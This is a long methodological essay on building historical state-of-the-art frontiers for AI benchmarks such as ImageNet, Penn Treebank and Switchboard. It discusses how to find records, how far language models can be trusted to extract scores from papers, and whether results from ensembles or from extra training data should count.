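Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), a page on a website that presents itself as a successor to Papers with Code, reports that Meta, the original site's owner, shut it down in July 2025. The Papers with Code address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the leaderboards are no longer public.

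Coursera notes that the Papers with Code data remain public under a licence that allows reuse. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* divides them into five datasets. The one with evaluation tables is the most useful for constructing a frontier. Another has about 576,000 papers with their abstracts, which helps with finding the original source of a score. The archive's files date from the end of July, according to its description.

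People who build a historical dataset from a frozen archive instead of a live site start from identical tables, so they can trace any disagreement to their own decisions. However, nobody will correct the archive's errors, so each builder has to find them again or use someone else's list of corrections.

A new version of the site appeared at a similar address in May 2026. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face announced it as a revival of the old one in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026). The new version added support for several metrics on one benchmark. Rogge uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, and was personally checking the results at launch. At that point the site had processed only prominent papers, mostly very recent, that Rogge already knew to be the best in their area.

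That makes sense for people who want to know which system is best today, but it doesn't yet help with a frontier around 2012. The selection method is also a problem, because the agents can't discover a forgotten record if somebody chooses only papers already known to hold records.

### Letting language models read the papers

A builder could use a language model to do the same job on older papers. Recent tests suggest that models rarely copy a number wrongly but often leave results out.

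Ritzert's collection is the most relevant example because it is meant to be complete. A language model first screens papers for relevance by title and abstract. A second model uses the introduction, the experiments and an outline of each table to match tables to datasets, and then extracts the scores. Ritzert found that current models copy numbers reliably and differ mainly in which rows they extract and how they standardise method names.

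Results can get lost when models read them from a table. In one test, Ritzert gave six models a table with 26 rows. None got a number wrong, but three skipped the same nine rows, apparently because these looked like minor variations on a method. One skipped variation scored 81.6 percent, higher than the 80.8 percent of the main version, which the models kept. Neither was the best result in the table, so the frontier would not have changed. If the models had skipped a record-setting result in the same way, it would have been missing from the frontier.

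Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) ran a stricter test in *MetaLead*. They recorded 3,568 results by hand from 43 papers, more than half of them for methods that the papers included only for comparison, and then asked language models to do the same. A result counted as correct only if it had the right task, training data, test data, metric and score, and the right label for whether the method was new, a variation or a comparison. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of extracted results that are correct with the share of true results that the model found, on a scale from 0 to 100. When models could choose tasks, datasets and metrics from a list, the best was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 48.9. Without a list, the best was OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 30.0.

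Those models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. With the list, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 99 percent of the scores but did much worse at naming the dataset behind them, with an F1 of about 82 for the test data. This is a serious weakness when constructing a frontier, because a correct score attached to the wrong version of a test is still an error.

Timmer and colleagues left out results that appear only in graphs, because the exact values are hard to read. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) gives some idea of the difficulty. In that study, AI agents extracted published curves that show which kinds of dark matter have been ruled out by experiments. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met the standard for accuracy and completeness on 52.6 percent of 272 curves. Incomplete curves were a more common problem than inaccurate points.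 A benchmark score is simpler than a curve, so this figure is probably too pessimistic for old papers with bar charts, but it suggests that a person should read any record that appears only in a graph.

None of these tests covers the years that matter most here. Ritzert's system needs a paper's source files from arXiv, the main preprint archive, where it could look for about 80 percent of recent papers from three large machine learning conferences. Many vision and speech papers from before 2012 were never on arXiv, and some exist only as scans. A model is still useful for searching a few hundred of these papers for tables that mention the benchmark, but a person has to confirm each possible record and should not assume a paper contains none because the model found none.

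### A search procedure

The quickest way to start is with the archived evaluation tables. The builder extracts every result on the chosen version of the test, checks whether higher or lower is better, sorts the results by date and draws a provisional frontier. This draft takes an afternoon and will contain errors, but it shows where the suspicious gaps are.

The collection by Eckersley and Nasser is worth adding because it reaches further back, merging several older efforts. These include Rodrigo Benenson's tables of image recognition results, a collection by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, and Katja Grace's study of algorithmic progress in six domains. According to the EFF's launch announcement, the compilers started with blog posts, specialist websites and review articles, then used research papers to fill the gaps. They asked contributors to focus on results that were at or near the frontier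 when published, which are the ones needed to construct it. They also acknowledged that their team was tiny and that, for roughly the first 100 entries, nobody had carefully checked which version of a paper a score came from.

Next, the builder opens the paper behind each provisional record, confirms the score in the results table and checks the earlier results the paper lists for comparison. If any of these would be a record, the builder finds it in its original paper before adding it to the dataset. The builder then checks that paper's comparison table in the same way, and continues back to the benchmark's first results. For the 2010 ImageNet test, this takes only a few steps. AlexNet's table lists the Fisher vector result and the competition winner's result, and the competition page confirms the winner's score as 28.19 percent.

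Tracing backwards finds only the results that later researchers chose to mention, so the builder also has to search forwards through the papers that cite the benchmark. Keyword searches are a poor substitute. *Automated Early Leaderboard Generation From Comparative Tables* (2018) found that papers experts had listed as the best on their task rarely appeared among the top results on two popular academic search engines. The builder also has to read competition pages in full, because a method that finished second, like Xerox's in 2010, may be the next to set a record.

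The builder should search hardest for results from the years just before the suspected break. AI Impacts followed this principle in its project on sudden jumps, because what happened between two known records matters less when there was clearly little progress between them. In the invented example above, finding the true 2011 result of 28 percent would cut the 2012 fall from 13 points to two.

It would still leave a false break, with the frontier dropping by 11 points in 2011. If the builder then finds the 2010 result of 30 percent, the drop moves to 2010 and shrinks to nine points. The break disappears only when the builder adds the 2009 result of 32 percent, which leaves eight points of progress in four years, the same two points a year as afterwards. A break that stays in the same year after a thorough search of the years before it is much more likely to be real than one that keeps moving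 back as the search goes on, which is a sign of missing data.

Searching for more results from before a break can shrink the fall at that date but can't enlarge it, because the best earlier result can only improve or stay the same. The search is therefore a fair test for anyone who believes in the break. Its effect on the rate of progress before the break is less predictable, since a good result from early in the period makes progress in the later years look slower.

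Knowing when to stop searching is harder. AI Impacts searched until its researchers felt they had found most of what was readily available, or had at least covered the critical periods thoroughly. It didn't count a point as a possible break if earlier data were probably missing. A builder can be more exact by borrowing the sampling method of Ott and colleagues. Suppose that 400 papers from 2009 to 2011 cite a benchmark, and the builder reads 100 of them at random without finding a new record. With 95 percent confidence, no more than about 3 percent of the papers contain one (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number read). The other 300 papers could still contain about nine records, so a benchmark of this size justifies reading them all, or at least their results tables.

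## Deciding whether combined models count

The 2010 ImageNet test has three records, with error rates of 28.2, 25.7 and 17.0 percent. The first two came from ensembles and the third from a single AlexNet network. Excluding ensembles removes the first two records and increases AlexNet's lead over the previous best result from 8.7 to 15.1 points.

### Why averaging lowers error

Suppose three classifiers sort photographs into cats and dogs, and each gets 30 percent of them wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on 0.3³ = 2.7 percent of the photographs, and exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9 percent. A majority vote fails only in these cases, so its error rate is 21.6 percent, although no single classifier has improved.

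*Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2000) explains that for a majority vote to be more accurate than the individual classifiers, each classifier has to be right more than half the time and their mistakes have to be independent. If 21 such classifiers were each wrong 30 percent of the time, their vote would be wrong only 2.6 percent of the time. Combining three identical classifiers would gain nothing, because they would all make the same mistakes.

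Real models share many of their mistakes. A majority vote among five independent networks, each with AlexNet's error of 18.2 percent, would be wrong about 4.5 percent of the time. Averaging AlexNet's five networks got the error down to only 16.4 percent. (The comparison is loose, since top-5 error allows five guesses per image.)

Even a small gain from combining models can set a record, and any team with enough computers can get one. AlexNet took about a week to train on two graphics cards, according to the team's description on the ImageNet (2012) results page. Training five such networks on the same machine takes about five weeks. A team that can train five will beat an equally skilled team that can train only one, which is a problem if the frontier is supposed to measure better methods rather than greater effort.

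### AlexNet's four scores

Krizhevsky and colleagues reported results for one network and for several, with and without extra training data:

| | Supplied data only | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% (validation) | 16.6% (validation) |
| Several networks | 16.4% (five networks, test) | 15.3% (seven networks, test) |

Only the left column isolates the effect of averaging, which lowered the error rate by 1.8 points. The 15.3 percent often quoted as AlexNet's winning score used two more networks and more data than the 16.4 percent, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the 1.1-point difference comes from each. The 15.3 percent also isn't a proper ensemble version of the 16.6 percent, because only two of its seven networks had learned from the extra images.

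ImageNet describes the two competition entries only by their training data and doesn't mention averaging, so a builder who relied on the descriptions would probably enter both results as single models. However, the names of the submitted files appear to list the networks, with five labels for one entry and seven for the other. Only four labels appear in both, although the paper describes the seven networks as the original five plus two more.

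### Applying the rule to both sides of the break

A single-model rule removes both records that came before AlexNet on the 2010 test. The researchers who set those records also published scores for single classifiers, so the earlier trend can still be drawn from those scores.

In the slides *ImageNet classification*, the winning group, Lin, Lv and colleagues (2010), reported an accuracy of about 65 percent for its best single method and 71.8 percent for six combined sets of features. The competition's official table, on ImageNet, has a matching entry from the same group that used one image encoding and had an error of 34.6 percent. The 25.7 percent result comes from Xerox's research centre, where Sánchez and Perronnin (2011), in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, averaged just two classifiers, the first of which had an error of 32.1 percent on its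 own.

| System | Classifiers | Top-5 error, 2010 test |
|---|---|---|
| NEC group, 2010 | 1 | 34.6% |
| NEC group, 2010 | 6 | 28.2% |
| Xerox, 2011 | 1 | 32.1% |
| Xerox, 2011 | 2 | 25.7% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 1 | 17.0% |

The earlier step is 2.5 points whether or not ensembles count, because combining classifiers lowered both older systems' error rates by 6.4 points. AlexNet's step is about three and a half times as large as the earlier one if ensembles count, and six times as large if they don't.

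Xerox's entry in the 2010 competition, which had an error of 33.6 percent, was probably a combination. *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification*, the team's slides (Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink, 2010), lists both colour features and SIFT, a standard description of the edges and textures in small patches of an image. If a single classifier did produce the result, it would be the first single-model record, and the earlier step would be only 1.5 points, which could change the old rate.

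Comparing a single model with an ensemble can understate or overstate the fall in error. The 8.7-point fall compares one network with an ensemble, because Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no ensemble score for the 2010 test. If averaging five networks had removed the same 1.8 points there as on the 2012 images, AlexNet would have reached about 15.2 percent, and the fall between ensembles would be 10.5 points. Comparing those five networks with Xerox's single classifier would make the fall 16.9 points. The estimated 15.2 percent shouldn't go on the frontier, but the frontier should include a note that the newest record is a single model and the older ones are ensembles.

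The 15.1-point fall between single models is also a flawed comparison, because Xerox's first classifier used only SIFT, which contains no colour information, while AlexNet's network worked directly from colour pixels. Xerox's second classifier added colour, so some of the 6.4 points that Xerox gained by combining classifiers came from information that a single AlexNet network already had.

The 2012 competition allows a fairer comparison. A team from Oxford described each image by SIFT and by colour, joined the two descriptions into one list of numbers, and trained one classifier per category on the result. This system had an error of 27.3 percent. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, added up the scores of classifiers trained on four kinds of features and had an error of 26.2 percent.

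| 2012 competition | Best older method | AlexNet, supplied data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 27.3% | 18.2% (validation) | 9.1 points |
| Several models | 26.2% | 16.4% | 9.8 points |

Here the single-model rule slightly reduces AlexNet's lead. The much larger lead on the 2010 test probably comes more from how Xerox's researchers added colour to their system than from deep learning.

A paper may use the word "ensemble" for a system that the rule doesn't exclude. Oxford's team used it for the 1,000 classifiers it had trained, one for each category. Each classifier recognizes only its own category, such as huskies or bonsai, so the system needs all of them to label an image. The rule applies to ensembles of several models that could each do the whole job alone.

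### Penn Treebank: when the largest gain came

On Penn Treebank, a rule on ensembles changes the date of the largest gain as well as its size. The usual score is perplexity. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques*, define it for a text of K words as

PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P_K)^(1/K),

where P₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first word before seeing it, P₂ the probability it gave to the second word after seeing the first, and so on. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 100 equally likely words. Lower is better.

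Averaging models' probabilities helps when the models do badly on different words, because a very low probability for the correct word raises perplexity sharply. Suppose one model gives two successive words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.002, and another gives them 0.002 and 0.2. Each has a perplexity of √(1/0.0004) = 50. Their average gives both words a probability of 0.101, for a perplexity of about 9.9.

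The best single model from Mikolov and colleagues was a recurrent neural network, which reads words in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. It had a perplexity of 124.7 on the test text. They combined such networks with almost every other kind of language model then available, from tables of word sequences to models of grammar, and reached 83.5. When they also let the weights of the models shift during the test, the perplexity fell to 79.4. The previous record, from their own earlier work, was 96.

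Three years later Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, reached 78.4 with one network. They used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't simply memorise the training text. Earlier attempts at dropout had disrupted the memory of recurrent networks, so they left the connections that carry it alone. They also averaged up to 38 copies of the network:

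| Networks averaged | Perplexity | Training time on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4 | 1 day |
| 2 | 73.6 | 2 days |
| 10 | 69.5 | 10 days |
| 38 | 68.7 | 38 days |

The second network lowered perplexity by 4.8 points, and the last 28 together lowered it by 0.8.

Points of perplexity are hard to compare across levels, since a fall from 120 to 110 is a smaller achievement than one from 80 to 70. A better unit is the bit, the change in the base-2 logarithm of perplexity, where halving the perplexity saves one bit per word. The gains in each period are then:

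| Period | Ensembles count | Single models only |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 96 → 79.4 (0.27 bits) | 131.3 → 124.7 (0.07 bits) |
| 2012–2013 | 79.4 → 72.9 (0.12 bits) | 124.7 → 107.5 (0.21 bits) |
| 2014 | 72.9 → 68.7 (0.09 bits) | 107.5 → 78.4 (0.46 bits) |

When ensembles are included, the frontier's largest gain comes in 2011 and progress then appears to slow, whereas without them little happens in 2011 and the largest gain comes in 2014. Someone looking for a break around 2012 could therefore report either a slowdown or an acceleration from the same set of papers, depending on whether they counted ensembles.

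The 131.3 in the table is the result for an older neural network that used information about grammar. Mikolov and colleagues describe it as the best on this test before recurrent networks. The 72.9 comes from *Context Dependent Recurrent Neural Network Language Model* (Mikolov and Zweig, 2012), whose network received a running summary of the text's topic. Zaremba and colleagues list the 72.9 as the result of combining several models.

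Some of these entries are harder to classify. Mikolov and colleagues list a model with a perplexity of 116.6 among the individual models, although it combines several simpler ones. Another, at 123.2, is a single recurrent network that keeps learning from the test text as it reads. Replacing the 124.7 entry would raise the single-model gain in 2011 to 0.17 bits with the first model or 0.09 bits with the second, both still smaller than the gain in 2014.

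For the 83.5, Mikolov and colleagues chose how much weight to give each model by minimising perplexity on the test text itself, because they lacked validation results for some models. They argue that validation text would have given almost the same weights, which is plausible, but a strict rule would exclude the score. For the 79.4, they avoided this problem by setting the weights from the words already read. Zaremba and colleagues' comparison table omits the 79.4 and lists 83.5 under Mikolov's 2012 doctoral thesis. Anyone who copied that table would place the earlier record a year late and four points too high.

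### What each frontier measures

The argument for counting ensembles is that a frontier should show the best achievable result. In 2011 combined models reached a perplexity of 79.4 on newspaper text, but a frontier that excluded them would put the best result at 124.7. Combining models was also a normal part of building a good system, and older image systems relied on it more than AlexNet did, so excluding ensembles would put them at a greater disadvantage. A single-model rule also loses data, because many teams published only combined scores. For example, all four of the Tokyo team's classification entries in 2012 combine several classifiers.

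The case against counting ensembles is that they obscure how much the underlying method improved. Zaremba and colleagues trained networks with and without dropout. Dropout cut the perplexity of a single network from 114.5 to 78.4, or by 0.55 bits, but it cut the perplexity of an average of ten networks from 80.0 to 69.5, or by only 0.20 bits. Averaging had already removed many of the errors that dropout prevents, so a frontier of ensembles shows less than half of the improvement from dropout.

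But a single-model rule doesn't remove effort from the comparison, because researchers can spend the same computing power on one bigger model. The networks without dropout were small and took two to three hours each to train, so ten of them took 20 to 30 hours. Combined, they reached 80.0. The large network with dropout took a day and reached 78.4. For about the same amount of computation, the new method's lead was 1.6 points rather than 36. Dropout mainly made a large network worth training. That was an important advance, but anyone building a frontier who wants to separate the effect of better methods from that of more effort has to record training time as well as the number of models.

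Researchers treated single models as a separate category. In *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) described their Penn Treebank perplexities as the best they knew of for a single model. One of their two test methods, however, ran the network 1,000 times with different parts switched off and averaged the outputs. They trained only one model, so the result is eligible for a single-model frontier, but it resembles an ensemble in everything except the compute used for training.

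### Keeping two frontiers and a model count

The best solution is to draw two frontiers from a single dataset, one that includes ensembles and one that doesn't. The dataset should have a column for the number of models, counting every separately trained model whose predictions affect the result. A system that joins features before training, as Oxford's does, counts as one model. Repeated runs of one trained network also count as one model, and are recorded in the column for the number of views per image or its equivalent for text.

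Counting the models in a combination can take some work. Mikolov and colleagues' table for the 83.5 result has 13 rows, but six have a weight of zero and contribute nothing, while two of the others are themselves combinations that draw on more than 20 recurrent networks. The right entry is therefore "at least 25". If a paper doesn't make clear how many models it used, the builder should enter "unknown" and leave the result off the single-model frontier.

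Ready-made tables rarely separate single models from combined ones. *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), an online table for Penn Treebank, has a clear written rule excluding methods that use statistics from the test text, but none for combined models. It lists a 2012 result of 98.3 among its single networks, though that result appears to combine a recurrent network with an older model based on word counts. Anyone who used the table as a single-model frontier would date some of the progress of 2013 and 2014 to 2012.

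Single-model scores are often in places that a search for records would skip, such as a team's weaker competition entries, its slides, or a sentence just before the final result. The 32.1 percent error for Xerox's single classifier comes from one such sentence, which gives it as 67.9 percent accuracy. These scores are worth looking for with every ensemble record from the years before a suspected break. A builder who finds none should mark the gap in the single-model frontier.

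## Deciding whether extra training data counts

In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft replaced the Gaussian mixture model in a speech recogniser with a deep network, trained on the same 309 hours of telephone calls. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seide and Li, 2012), a short summary of the work, reports that word error rate on a Switchboard test fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. Word error rate is the number of word mistakes divided by the number of words spoken. But the group's best older recogniser, trained on about 2,000 hours, already had an error rate of 18.6 percent. The deep network's improvement over the older method is therefore 8.9 points if only recognisers trained on the 309 hours are compared, but 0.1 points if any training data are allowed.

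### Four kinds of extra data

Researchers can go beyond the supplied training data in several ways. They can add labelled examples of the same task, such as more transcribed calls. They can pretrain a network on another dataset and then adjust it to the benchmark. They can add unlabelled data, such as recordings without transcripts. Or they can make altered copies of the supplied data, for instance by mirroring photographs. Three rules are common, and they treat these cases differently:

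| Kind of data | Supplied data only | No extra labels | Anything except the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labelled examples of the task | excluded | excluded | eligible |
| Pretraining on another labelled dataset | excluded | excluded | eligible |
| Extra unlabelled data | excluded | eligible | eligible |
| Altered copies of the supplied data | eligible | eligible | eligible |

Results that use altered copies of the supplied training data should stay eligible, because the copies contain no new examples and anybody can make them. AlexNet was trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the supplied photographs. On MNIST, the record-setting systems from 1998 to 2010 were all trained on shifted or distorted digits, so a rule against altered copies would remove almost all of that frontier.

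Extra unlabelled data made little difference in speech recognition at the time. Hinton and colleagues describe a network trained on 24 hours of spoken Bing searches that got 69.6 percent of test sentences right. Adding more recordings without labels raised this to 69.8 percent, while adding the same amount with labels raised it to 71.7 percent. The distinction between labelled and unlabelled data matters far more for recent language models, because they learn mostly from unlabelled text and a rule that bars only extra labels excludes very little.

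Searching papers for the word "pretraining" can wrongly flag results as using extra data. In speech papers from around 2011, the word usually means a first stage of training on the same recordings without their transcripts. Microsoft's network had such a stage but used no extra speech, so it is eligible under a rule that limits training to 309 hours of speech.

Extra text is harder to judge. A conventional speech recogniser has an acoustic model, which matches sounds to parts of words, and a language model, which estimates how likely different word sequences are. Both of Microsoft's 309-hour systems used a language model trained on transcripts of 2,000 hours of calls from the Fisher collection and on other written text. A strict rule allowing only supplied data would therefore exclude both the 27.4 and 18.5 results.

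Extra text can also improve scores considerably. Stolcke and colleagues (2006), in *Recent innovations in speech to text transcription*, added web text to the language model of a Mandarin recogniser, and the share of wrong characters fell from 38.8 to 36.1 percent. A workable rule for Switchboard is to limit the recorded speech used for training, allow any text, and note which text each system used. This matches what researchers did. *Deep Speech* (2014) notes that many of them trained on only the 300 hours of Switchboard calls, and its own 300-hour system used a language model built from Fisher and Switchboard transcripts.

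### Switchboard with the same recordings

Microsoft's 309-hour comparison is a good test of the method because both recognisers were trained on the same calls, used the same language model, and transcribed each test call in a single pass without adjusting to the speaker. Hinton and colleagues also list the intermediate steps. A network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 29.4 percent, worse than the Gaussian mixture system. Adding neighbouring moments of sound to its input reduced the error to 25.7 percent, and spreading about the same number of parameters over seven layers reduced it to 19.6 percent. Smaller refinements accounted for the remaining improvement.

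The older 2,000-hour system differed in more than its data. It went over each call several times, adapted to each speaker, and combined the output of several recognisers. Yu and colleagues give its scores on three sets of calls:

| Test calls | Older method, 309 hours | Deep network, 309 hours | Older method, 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 test, Fisher calls | 27.4% | 18.5% | 18.6% |
| 2003 test, Switchboard calls | 37.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% |
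| 2000 test, Switchboard calls | 23.6% | 16.1% | 17.1% |

If any training data is allowed, the deep network is ahead by 0.1 points on one set of calls and by one point on another. On the third it is 2.3 points behind, so it wouldn't set a record there. The often-quoted 27.4 and 18.5 come from the first row. Someone who used the second row instead would record an improvement of 10.1 points if extra data is excluded and none if it is allowed.

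### How much of the difference came from data

Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014) came closest to testing whether 1,700 more hours of speech were worth as much as deep learning. In *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, they trained Gaussian mixture systems and deep networks on about 300 hours of Switchboard calls, then on about 2,100 hours of Switchboard and Fisher calls together. Half of the 2000 test consists of Switchboard calls between strangers, and the other half comes from a harder collection called CallHome.

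| Test half | Method | 300 hours | 2,100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Gaussian mixture | 21.7% | 21.9% |
| Switchboard | best deep network | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| CallHome | Gaussian mixture | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| CallHome | best deep network | 26.0% | 23.0% |

Training on seven times as much speech didn't help either method on the Switchboard half, but it helped both on CallHome, by 4.2 and 3.0 points. The deep networks' lead changed little with the extra data, falling from 7.4 to 6.9 points on Switchboard and from 10.1 to 8.9 on CallHome. The comparison is imperfect because the recipes differed somewhat between the two sizes and the Fisher transcripts are slightly less accurate.

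This suggests that most of the older system's 6.5-point gain on the 2000 test, from 23.6 to 17.1 percent, came from its repeated passes, speaker adaptation and combining. *Deep Speech* also lists a Gaussian mixture system from 2013 that reached 18.6 percent on the same calls. (The match with the score on the Fisher calls is a coincidence.) *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists a deep network from the same paper as the Gaussian mixture system, and says it was trained on Switchboard calls alone. If the Gaussian mixture system used the same recordings, as seems likely, careful engineering could deliver about five of the 6.5 points without any extra speech.

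A rule about data can remove the break for reasons that have little to do with data. The 2,000-hour system is also an ensemble, so a single-model rule would exclude it even if extra data were allowed. The fall would then go back to 8.9 points unless somebody found a good single recogniser trained on the larger set. A builder who changes one rule at a time should check what else is lost with each excluded result.

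Results differed on other speech tasks. On English broadcast news, Hinton and colleagues report that features from a deep network cut the error rate from 18.8 to 17.5 percent with 50 hours of training speech, but only from 16.0 to 15.5 percent with 430 hours. The older system with 430 hours therefore beat the deep one with 50. On Google's voice searches and dictation, a deep network trained on 5,870 hours had an error rate of 12.3 percent, against 16.0 percent for an older system trained on far more. That improvement would count under any limit on training data, though Google's recordings were private, so nobody else could compete on them.

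### One Switchboard test from 2000 to 2015

A comparison between two methods isn't yet a frontier. Microsoft's 27.4 and 23.6 percent were fair baselines for a single-pass system, but a frontier needs the best earlier result that meets the rule. Saon and colleagues recall that Cambridge University reached 19.3 percent in the 2000 evaluation, apparently on the same Switchboard calls as in the last row of Microsoft's results. The system can't have learned from Fisher calls, because nobody had recorded them yet. A draft frontier for that test looks like this:

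| Date | System | Training speech | Error | Record with Switchboard-sized data | Record with any data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cambridge, older method | no Fisher calls | 19.3% | yes | yes |
| by 2011 | Microsoft, older method | 2,000 hours | 17.1% | not eligible | yes |
| 2011 | Microsoft, deep network | 309 hours | 16.1% | yes | yes |
| 2013 | Deep network listed in *Deep Speech* | about 300 hours | 12.6% | yes | yes |
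| 2014 | IBM, deep networks | about 300 hours | 10.4% | yes | yes |
| 2015 | IBM, deep networks | 1,975 hours | 8.0% | not eligible | yes |

If training data is limited to roughly the size of Switchboard, the first deep network lowers the error by 3.2 points, less than half the 7.5 points in Microsoft's comparison. If any data is allowed, the drop is one point. Neither is a large drop after eleven years, and the faster progress afterwards stands out more. Under both rules, the error fell by about 0.3 points a year from 2000 to 2011 and by about two points a year after that. On this test, the choice of rule changes the size of the 2011 drop but not the later acceleration, which looks more like a change in slope than a one-time shift in level.

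This draft has few results from the early years, however. Saon and colleagues report that IBM's winning system in a 2004 government evaluation had an error rate of 15.2 percent, which they call the height of technological development for Gaussian mixture systems. That system transcribed different calls from those in the 2000 test, so its score can't go on the same line. But if it would have done about as well on the 2000 test, Microsoft's 16.1 percent was never a record when any training data is allowed, and the first deep-learning record came in 2013. The error rate would also have fallen by about a percentage point a year from 2000 to 2004, then stalled for years. Finding IBM's score on the 2000 calls is therefore worth more effort than refining anything after 2011.

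Some older systems also used neural networks. In 2006, Stolcke and colleagues substantially improved a Gaussian mixture system by giving it extra features from small networks. Anyone building a frontier should label such systems by what they contained, rather than assume that no system before 2011 used neural networks.

After 2011, extra speech took a while to pay off. In the comparison by Saon and colleagues, two deep systems trained on Switchboard and Fisher calls scored 12.6 and 15.0 percent on the 2000 test, while IBM's earlier system, with Switchboard calls alone, scored 10.4. Only IBM's 2015 system, which also had a much stronger language model, separated the two frontiers. (Papers give the size of the Switchboard collection as 262, 300 or 309 hours, depending on how they count. The dataset should record the name of the collection as well as the hours.)

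### PASCAL VOC and pretraining on ImageNet

In object detection, the rule about data has the opposite effect. A detector has to find every object in a photograph and draw a box around it. PASCAL VOC, the older competition in this task, had one track for systems trained only on its own images and another for systems trained on anything except the test images. Detectors are scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

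Girshick, Donahue and colleagues described R-CNN, the deep network that changed this benchmark, in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013). They took an AlexNet-type network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, adjusted it to VOC's 20 categories, and applied it to regions of each image that might contain an object. In the published version of the paper, R-CNN scores 53.7 on the VOC 2010 test. Regionlets, one of the strongest older detectors, scores 39.7 on the same test in Eckersley and Nasser's tracker.

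If outside data is allowed, R-CNN improves on Regionlets by 14 points. If entries may use only the supplied data, R-CNN isn't eligible, and the frontier stays near 40 until a system trained on VOC images alone scores higher. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the benchmark shows one of the largest breaks in computer vision in 2013 or no break.

Pretraining mattered because the datasets differed so much in scale. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, VOC 2010 had 19,737 images and ILSVRC 2010 had 1,461,406, or 74 times as many. A network as large as AlexNet has little chance of learning good features from VOC 2010 alone.

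One objection to the supplied-data rule here is that older methods could also have used outside images but gained less from them. When NEC's Regionlets group entered ILSVRC's own detection task in 2013, adding the competition's classification images to its training data raised its score by only 1.3 points, from 19.6 to 20.9. Applying what a network had learned on one dataset to another was one of the main advances of deep learning, and a supplied-data rule hides it.

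An objection to the any-data rule is that the VOC break isn't independent of the ImageNet one. R-CNN started from the kind of network that had won ILSVRC 2012, trained on the same collection of images. Counting both breaks therefore partly counts the same advance twice. The VOC result is good evidence that AlexNet's features were useful elsewhere, but weaker evidence that progress jumped a second time.

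### ILSVRC's supplied and outside entries

ILSVRC had no official track for outside data in image classification until 2014, but AlexNet's team in 2012 and the winning company, Clarifai, in 2013 also submitted entries that used it. The top-5 errors were:

| Year | Best with supplied data | Best with extra data | Frontier with any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.4% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
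| 2014 | 6.7% | 11.4% | 6.7% |

AlexNet's extra-data entry included networks pretrained on a much larger release of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the competition's 1,000 categories. That release didn't contain the test answers, because the organisers collected new test images for the competition. The 1.1-point difference can't all be attributed to the extra data, because the entry also averaged more networks. In 2013 the difference was half a point, and the organisers' 99.9 percent confidence intervals for the two entries overlap slightly.

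By 2014 the best entry in the outside-data track was much worse than the best in the supplied-data track, because the strongest classification teams had entered the supplied-data track. A frontier that allows any training data therefore has to take the better of the two tracks' scores each year. A plot of only the outside-data entries would show progress stopping in 2014, when the error on the real frontier fell by more than four points.

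Including results that used extra training data makes the 2012 break slightly larger and the progress after it slightly slower. The fall in error from the 2011 winner to AlexNet grows from 9.4 to 10.5 points, while the next two falls shrink from 4.7 and 5.0 points to 4.1 and 4.5.

The more common mistake is to compare a result that used extra training data with one that didn't. People often say AlexNet won by about 11 points, and Freiesleben and Zezulka give that figure in their 2026 paper. It is the difference between the runner-up's 26.2 percent error, achieved with only the supplied images, and AlexNet's 15.3 percent, achieved with extra data. With only the supplied images, AlexNet's error was 16.4 percent, so the like-for-like gap is 9.8 points.

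Even the competition's organisers mislabelled a score. For the task of classifying and locating a single object, Russakovsky and colleagues say they compare only systems trained on the supplied data, but the 33.5 percent error they give for 2012 comes from AlexNet's extra-data entry. Its supplied-data entry had an error of 34.2 percent. The difference is small, but it shows why every score needs a note about its training data.

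### When the supplied data grow

A rule limiting entries to the supplied data keeps training data constant only if the organisers supply the same data each year. In ILSVRC's detection task, the winning score rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014. The organisers enlarged the training set between those years, and the 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, also used the classification images as outside data.

Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate these effects by comparing systems trained with and without the additions. The larger detection set raised one detector's score by 3.7 points and R-CNN's by 3.1. Adding the classification images raised NEC's score by 1.3 points and the University of Amsterdam's by 3.4. They conclude that the added data account for roughly one to four points, and that the 21.3-point rise came mostly from better algorithms.

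Their estimates make more sense as one to four points for each addition. If the two effects simply add up, the data contributed between 4.4 and 7.1 points, or about a fifth to a third of the rise. Most of it still needs another explanation. The Amsterdam team's results allow a closer look, because they change one thing at a time:

| Amsterdam's method | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2013 detection set | 22.6 |
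| 2013 | 2014 detection set | 26.3 |
| 2014 | 2014 detection set | 32.0 |
| 2014 | 2014 detection set and classification images | 35.4 |

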